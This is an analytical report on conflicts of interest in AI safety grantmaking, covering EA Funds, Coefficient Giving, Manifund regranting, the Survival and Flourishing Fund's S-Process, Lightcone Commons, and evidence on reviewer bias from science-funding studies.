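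Both chairs agreed to step down, one in August and the other in October. EA Funds said it was unlikely to let anyone hold both jobs again, but did not firmly commit to this. The head of EA Funds would meet a different board member. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a matching offer of $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund over six months.

EA Funds hoped that the change would make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds reported several conversations with fund managers who wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he or Open Philanthropy's evaluator thought necessary. A recusal rule would not have caught this deference, because it did not involve a personal tie to an applicant. But the managers did not all defer. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (2023), a reader asked why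 Open Philanthropy did not support the fund's best opportunities itself, given that the fund's chair worked there. Habryka replied that he disagreed with many of Open Philanthropy's decisions and that it was not set up to handle so many applications.

The separation reduced Open Philanthropy's role in running the funds more than it reduced the funds' reliance on its money. Open Philanthropy still provided two-thirds of every matched sum, although other donors now determined how much it paid. Friendships between staff at Open Philanthropy and EA Funds presumably continued. Independence was also expensive, as even with the match, EA Funds expected the Long-Term Future Fund to fall about $640,000 short of the $1 million a month it thought the fund could spend well.

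### Coefficient Giving's policy

To manage personal ties, each grant investigator at Coefficient Giving keeps a private list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their grantmaking. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors, people they have mentored, anyone who supports them financially, and any other interest that might cause a conflict. Housemates are not a separate category, so an investigator would have to list one as a close friend or under "any other interest".

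Investigators update the list of conflicts at least once a year, and Coefficient Giving encourages them to add new ones as they arise. The legal team reviews the list, consulting the organisation's leaders and sometimes the investigator, and recommends what to do. The investigator may only have to tell the other people who approve the grant. In more serious cases, an independent reviewer evaluates the project or the investigator steps aside from the investigation. The choice depends on how strong the conflict is, how biased the decision might be or look, and whether another suitable reviewer is available. At the start of each investigation or renewal, the investigator must make sure their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the agreed steps. Failing to disclose a conflict can count as a performance issue, but disclosing too much never does.

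Involving the lawyers is better than leaving the matter to the investigator's immediate colleagues, who may also know the applicant. Telling the approvers is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Hazell describes how grantmakers have to explain and advocate for good projects to senior people who lack the time or background to investigate them, so an approver who knows that the investigator is the applicant's friend may still have only the investigator's account to rely on.

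Coefficient Giving's current policy differs somewhat from Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, which was online in 2025. Under the older version, the legal team drew up a list of "material conflicts" that required the investigator to take certain steps. The legal team now "recommends" measures, but the text still refers to required steps, so the practice may be the same. Coefficient Giving also dropped several examples, including an investigator handling a grant to a friend or romantic partner.

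The main addition is a section on boards, which generally discourages Coefficient Giving's staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, because a director's duties of loyalty and confidentiality can conflict with their job. It suggests that they attend as observers or give detailed feedback instead. In 2017, Open Philanthropy treated Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board as a main benefit of the grant.

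The published policy does not automatically require recusal for any tie, even a romantic relationship with the applicant. Coefficient Giving does not commit to publishing conflicts, recusals or even yearly totals, and the summary does not cover whether a recused investigator may still advise colleagues. Outsiders therefore cannot check how often the lawyers choose the mildest remedy, or how often they do so because no other reviewer was available. One forum critic had suggested publishing the share of funding in each area that went to organisations whose leaders had ever had an intimate relationship with a grantmaker. Publishing that figure would not require naming anyone, though readers might guess who was involved in an area with only a few grantees.

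### Evidence from science funding

AI safety funders have published no data showing whether recusal works. The nearest substitute is research on scientific peer review, some of which supports the critics' claim about shared networks. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) examined reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, a journal that asks reviewers to judge only scientific validity. The study measured closeness by co-authorship, counting an author's co-author as one step away and a co-author's co-author as two. Each step closer added about 0.11 points to a reviewer's score on a scale from 1 to 4.

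Reviewers who had little to gain from helping the author, such as co-authors of co-authors, still gave higher scores than reviewers with more distant ties. Teplitskiy and colleagues concluded that scientists in the same school of thought favour each other's work, and that excluding the closest reviewers does not remove the bias. They recommended choosing reviewers from different networks. But their data cannot show whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh, and an outsider judging AI safety grants would also have a school of thought.

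Swedish research concerns grants more directly. Wennerås and Wold found in 1997, as Teplitskiy and colleagues recount, that applicants for Swedish medical fellowships who shared an institution with a reviewer got an extra 0.22 points on a 0-to-4 scale. Sandström and Hällsten repeated the analysis ten years later with newer applications and found a bonus of about 15%. The Swedish Research Council replied in the medical journal Läkartidningen that recorded conflicts and higher scores could coincide without nepotism, and that finding the cause would need further study. The objection is fair, since strong applicants may cluster at the institutions that supply reviewers. But the reply also implies that the council had recorded these conflicts. If the reviewers with conflicts then stayed out of the scoring, any favouritism must have come from their colleagues, as the forum critics feared.

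Sandström and Hällsten proposed putting non-researchers in charge of the process. The council objected that a recent evaluation of the European Research Council had recommended review by established researchers. Habryka had defended experts with conflicts of interest in much the same way.

The best evidence on what a funder loses by excluding such experts comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), the economist Danielle Li linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that judged them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Because good scientists get more citations, she compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members, who had more influence than temporary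 members with similar qualifications. She measured the quality of both funded and rejected applications by matching them to the applicants' later publications, using only articles that appeared too early for the grant to have affected them.

Li found that committee members close to an applicant brought both bias and better information. In the 2013 draft, each additional permanent member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. Teplitskiy and colleagues report that the published version puts the figure at 2.2%. Committees were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones when a permanent member worked in the applicant's area. If committees had treated close applicants as strangers, the quality of funded research, measured by later publications and citations, would have been 2% to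 3% lower. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) concluded more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

The draft also models a reviewer who advises a committee but does not make the decision, much like a recused fund manager who may still give information. Let U be the value of the committee's best alternative use of the money and B the extra benefit the reviewer gets if a related project receives a grant. An unbiased reviewer recommends projects with an expected quality above U, while a biased one recommends anything above U − B. The committee knows which projects are related to the reviewer, and it follows the advice only if the bias is small enough.

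Suppose U is 10 and expected quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 14. With a bias of 2, the reviewer recommends everything above 8. Those projects average 11, so the committee should follow the advice even though some of them are worth less than 10. With a bias of 5, the reviewer recommends everything above 5. The average falls to 9.5, so the committee should reject them all. The reviewer's advice is therefore still biased even without a vote, and the committee needs some idea of how strong the bias is. EA Funds let managers report a conflict without specifying its kind, which protects their privacy but makes their advice harder to discount.

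The NIH results apply only partly to AI safety funding. Li measured closeness of research interests, and a reviewer who has cited an applicant may never have met them. Teplitskiy and colleagues also say that standard policy is to recuse the closest reviewers, such as co-authors and dissertation advisers. Li's estimate is therefore best read as the value of keeping experts with moderate ties, and it helps little in deciding whether a housemate or partner should vote. NIH committees also have dozens of members who vote anonymously, so one biased person matters less than on a panel of three or at a funder where one investigator makes the case for a grant. Citations also give NIH a rough measure of quality that AI safety funders lack.

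Some harms of closeness do not appear in citation counts. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warned that students from minorities or rural institutions might decide not to enter a field that looks clubby. These students would not appear in a funder's application data.

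## Public regranting and pooled funding rounds, 2023 to 2026

Recusal only works if somebody else can take over the decision. Manifund has no committee to do that, because each of its regrantors decides alone how to spend a budget. When it launched its regranting programme in July 2023, it relied instead on publishing the grants so that outsiders could object.

### From proposal to payment

Manifund modelled its regranting programme on the FTX Future Fund's, which by Manifund's account distributed about $100 million in six months. Manifund started with about $2 million, most of it from one anonymous donor, and 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. Its regrantors were volunteers, unlike the Future Fund's, who were paid.

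A donor gives money to Manifund's charity and divides it among regrantors. A regrantor looks for a project, usually by talking to the person who would run it, though anyone can post a proposal on the site. The regrantor chooses an amount and writes up the reasons. Manifund's staff check that the grant is genuine, legal and within the charity's mission, then credit the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdraws the money. Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation.

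Manifund's site shows who gave each grant, who received it, the amount, the purpose and the reasons for it. Regrantors may fund their own projects, though staff examine these grants more closely before paying them. Staff can veto any grant for any reason, but Manifund promises to "strongly defer to regrantors' judgement". The rules do not require regrantors to disclose ties to recipients, so readers who don't already know of a friendship learn of it only if the regrantor mentions it.

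### The budgets for Manifund's own staff

An anonymous commenter on the launch announcement questioned two of the $50,000 budgets, which had gone to Manifund's founder and to the staff member who programmed its website. The commenter wrote that the two were dating and that the staff member was young and had no record as a grantmaker, and asked whether Manifund was choosing people it knew and liked. The founder replied that they had married the month before. He had hired her for six weeks of consulting after checking with the charity's board of advisers, and had since made the job full-time.

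He defended the budgets by saying that the two of them had to make real grants to build a good product for other regrantors. The staff member wrote that she had been uncomfortable with the idea and had at first told him she didn't want to do it. But she wrote that using the site as a regrantor had led her to improve its questions about each grant and its display of projects that needed more money.

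Critics accepted the testing but thought the budget was too large. One suggested $10,000, with each grant a fifth of the size. An experienced grantmaker was somewhat sympathetic to a budget of $5,000 or $10,000 but thought the test needed real money, because with pretend money applicants would be doing the tester a favour instead of seeking a grant. The founder replied that $10,000 would cover only one grant, equal to a month or two of one person's salary.

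The critics' argument was stronger. Manifund had invited requests from $1,000 upwards, so staff could have made several small grants with $10,000 and tested the same forms and payments. The need for testing was also a reason to give staff budgets, but not to let them set their own. The anonymous donor had nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets, while Manifund's team had chosen those with $50,000 budgets, including themselves.

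The founder had told the main donor about this in advance, and one commenter thought the donor was the person with standing to object. That is a good answer for the donor's own money, because the donor could have refused. The board of advisers is weaker support, because the founder said he had consulted it about hiring his future wife but did not mention asking it about her budget.

Publicity helped up to a point, since Manifund had to explain itself and readers could look up the two grants the regrantor had recommended so far. But the launch announcement had not mentioned the relationship. The commenter had met her in person, while someone who knew only what was on the site would have had no reason to object. The commenter also stayed anonymous, and another reader called the way the discussion had singled her out hurtful. People who hope for a grant have good reason not to raise such concerns.

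### The Timaeus grant

Manifund's favourite example of a good grant also involved a tie between a funder and a recipient. In 2023 four regrantors gave $143,200 to a small team studying how structure forms inside neural networks during training. The team later became the research organisation Timaeus. The main contributor to the grant had mentored Timaeus's founder in a training programme for AI safety researchers. Another of the four regrantors was the staff member whose budget had caused the dispute.

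In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025), who works for Manifund, counts the mentoring in the grant's favour. Richardson argues that donors can tell from public information that the mentor is an expert, but need him to act on what he privately knows about promising projects. Karnofsky made much the same argument for hits-based giving. The Timaeus grant had an extra safeguard because three other regrantors also spent part of their budgets on it, though they may have been following the mentor's lead.

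Timaeus later received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among other grants. Its founder told Richardson that the public record had probably helped by showing other funders who was backing the work. If so, the later grants are weak evidence that the first one was impartial, because the later funders relied partly on who the first regrantors were.

By 2026 Timaeus had merged with Resolution and received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculated that its regrants to Timaeus, treated as an investment, would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had budgeted for regranting since 2023. It presented its funding of Timaeus as one of several early hits and argued that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program".

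A grant doesn't buy shares, so the $7.6 million measures what a later funder was willing to spend, not what the research achieved. Even if the two were the same, the calculation would show only that the programme had been worth its cost, not that the regrantors had chosen fairly. If a regrantor funds ten former students, each with a 10% chance of a great success, there is a 65% chance that at least one will succeed. If ten strangers had each had a 20% chance, favouritism would have halved the expected number of successes, but the regrantor's list of successes could look just as impressive.

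A better test would compare the results of all grants regrantors made to people they already knew with the results of all grants they made to strangers. If regrantors hold people they know to a lower standard, those people's projects should do worse on average. Manifund already publishes the grants, so it would mainly need to add whether the regrantor knew the recipient. The comparison would still be rough, because one result as large as Timaeus would outweigh all the others.

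### What publicity misses

Public scrutiny works best on ties that anyone can look up. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, used $250,000 of his regranting budget for a new publication at his own organisation. Richardson thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting, because donors who admired the organisation could have given to it directly, and those who wanted Hendrycks to find good projects elsewhere gained nothing. Richardson wanted such grants to be treated with extra scepticism but not banned. Hendrycks objected to the grant being listed among the less suitable ones, noting that the publication was only a couple of weeks old.

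Friendships are harder to look up, and so are the details of some projects. When Manifund launched, it advised people with sensitive projects to apply to other funders, but a regrantor later gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group, for a test of AI models whose details were confidential. The names and the amount were public, but Richardson complained that there was too little information to judge whether the project might speed up AI development.

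Public disclosure also can't reveal the people a regrantor never talked to. Manifund advertised regrantors' personal networks as a way to find projects that established funders missed, but its staff admitted that the first group of regrantors was heavily American and centred on the Bay Area. Most grants were supposed to start with a conversation, although anyone could post a proposal, which made some outsiders visible.

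### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lets individuals direct money on their own judgement, but it combines this with recusal. Under its 2021 rules, evaluators looked through the list of applicants and declared their conflicts of interest. They voted on each declared conflict at their first meeting, and voted again if a new one came up. An evaluator with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant, but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to that applicant. Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four rounds, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the core process has stayed the same since then, apart from a new preliminary stage.

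Recusal harms an applicant less under the S-Process than on a committee that averages votes, because each evaluator's share of the money goes to the projects that person values most. The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the system to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024).

Suppose an evaluator wants a housemate's project to receive $200,000 and a colleague wants it to receive $150,000. The two would share the first $150,000, and the evaluator would pay the last $50,000. If the evaluator recuses themselves, the colleague can still provide $150,000. If a committee were deciding instead, the application might fail without its strongest supporter.

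An undeclared tie does more damage under this system because an evaluator can fund a housemate's project even if no colleague likes it. Other evaluators can object publicly but can't outvote them. In 2024 the fund recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute even though two objections appeared beside its name.

The 2025 round shows how the rule should work in practice. Two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on AI risk, were among the six evaluators on the main panel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $46,000 came from that panel. Almost all the rest came from a separate panel of three. This is consistent with both leaders having recused themselves, though the fund did not publish recusals. The other evaluators still knew whose organisation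 they were judging. Outsiders cannot make the same check for the three evaluators who stayed anonymous.

Many applicants never reach the evaluators. To be sure of a place in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, an applicant first needed a "speculation grant" from one of several people with budgets for quick decisions. According to the fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Evaluators could add others, but rarely did. The published results leave out the applicants who were turned away, so a bias at this stage would be almost invisible in them.

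Evaluators had little time for the applicants who did get through. The 2026 round had about 200 applications, and the fund told evaluators to expect about 30 hours of work, or nine minutes per application. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one evaluator wrote that they thought they had read no application in full. Staff replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50. Even so, evaluators this short of time will rely on what they already know, which helps applicants they have met, including those whose ties to them are too weak to count as conflicts.

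In 2026 the company that helps carry out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants also began consulting nine outside organisations about 30 to 35 proposals, some of which it might refuse to handle. It wanted advice from groups working in the same areas as the applicants. The fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) names four of the nine. Three of those four, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had been recommended for money in the 2025 round, and they could have been judging their rivals or partners. The organisations' opinions were not binding, but the company used them in its decisions. It kept each organisation's answers confidential, so an applicant cannot find out whether a competitor advised against it.

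### Closing the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers decided to close it in 2026 and had to decide what to do with the remaining money. The departing head explained that other funders now made similar grants, that the managers had better uses for their time, and that some of the most promising grants had caused legal difficulties for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The managers chose not to give the fund's name to a new team because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

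The plan for the remaining balance followed the same reasoning. The Long-Term Future Fund would distribute up to three-quarters of the money under its managers' direct oversight, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the S-Process. The rest would go to the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds' replacement for the Long-Term Future Fund.

Habryka was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which was providing the money, and the founder of Lightcone Commons, the platform receiving it. He and the departing head also planned to take part in the first round, which gave him a role in choosing projects. The platform normally charges 3% for itself and 2% for evaluators, which would have come to about $100,000 on the roughly $2 million the fund was expected to contribute. Lightcone waived both fees to avoid any perception of a conflict of interest.

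The waiver removed the most direct gain, but a larger first round still helps a new platform attract applicants and other funders. The fund had also forwarded almost all its current applications to the platform, with the applicants' consent. The departing head did not say in the announcement whether Habryka had recused himself when the managers chose the platform.

The head mainly argued that donors had trusted these managers, who would still make the final decisions. That is a good reason for the managers to keep control of the money, but a weaker reason to use a platform run by one of them, since they could have kept approving grants themselves. The better argument for the platform is that they could read other evaluators' opinions and share the cost of grants with other funders.

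### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund started with about $1 million and a full-time head, and was hiring a second grantmaker. Full-time staff are less likely than the old fund's part-time managers to receive applications from their own organisations or colleagues, but they still have ties from earlier jobs. The new head co-founded Impact Academy, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for a $72,000 grant in 2024. With only two grantmakers, a recusal would leave one person to decide. The old fund's departing head, who helped arrange the starting grant, will advise the new one.

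EA Funds promised a public database of grants for its Transformative AI Fund and quarterly reports with a selection of write-ups, the first by the end of 2026. Grants that need privacy will appear only in the totals. Neither the launch announcement nor the fund's page includes a conflict-of-interest rule, though EA Funds' older policy, which made recusal the default, may still apply.

### Lightcone Commons

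Funders on Lightcone Commons can follow evaluators, choose projects themselves, or do both. The first round was expected to distribute about $20 million, with recommendations due by late October 2026. A second round was due in January 2027. No participant can block another's grant, and Lightcone Commons advertises "no vetoes or constraints" on its recommendations.

In 2020 Habryka defended letting conflicted managers vote, partly because their colleagues could veto a suspicious grant. His platform drops that safeguard. The justification is that the money no longer belongs to a common pool, so a funder who distrusts an evaluator can follow someone else. By default, funders and evaluators can see one another's rankings, and funders can read most evaluations before committing money. This gives funders more warning than Manifund's donors get, but it doesn't help rejected applicants or the public.

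It also depends on funders noticing a problem. Mowshowitz, who was to be an evaluator in the first round, expected most new funders to be very busy people with expertise in other areas. Such funders are unlikely to know who lives with whom, and evaluators may use pseudonyms. The launch announcement has no equivalent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's vote on declared conflicts, but Habryka planned to keep almost all of that fund's process, so the vote may have carried over.

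Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, whichever project receives it, so the fee gives them no extra reason to favour a friend. However, it could encourage them to please funders and to recommend spending money now when it might be better to wait.

### Money from AI company employees

Many of the new funders may work for AI companies. Mowshowitz expected a lot of money from people who can sell their shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. EA Funds cited an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to planned philanthropic spending. Manifund wrote that many of its best regrantors had been AI lab employees, and in 2026 it asked lab employees to fund part of their own regranting budgets.

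These donors can have a conflict of interest even if they don't know any applicants, because research on regulation or safety tests of their employer's models may change the value of their shares. Apollo Research, which received $335,000 from Manifund's regrantors in 2023, has since tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. An employee of either company who funded work like this would be paying for tests of their own employer's models, but might also be unusually well placed to judge the testers' competence. Grantmakers who depend on such donors may avoid projects that would embarrass the company, even if nobody asks them to.

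Manifund's appeal, EA Funds' launch announcement and Mowshowitz's post all welcome the money, but none of them proposes a rule for grants that affect a donor's employer. Mowshowitz worried mainly that donors might lose normal friendships or let people with other interests capture their decisions, and that evaluators might not keep their own judgement. Donors cannot recuse themselves in the ordinary way, because the money is theirs, but they could let an evaluator with no ties to their employer decide. On Lightcone Commons, however, the donor could still drop that evaluator before the next round.
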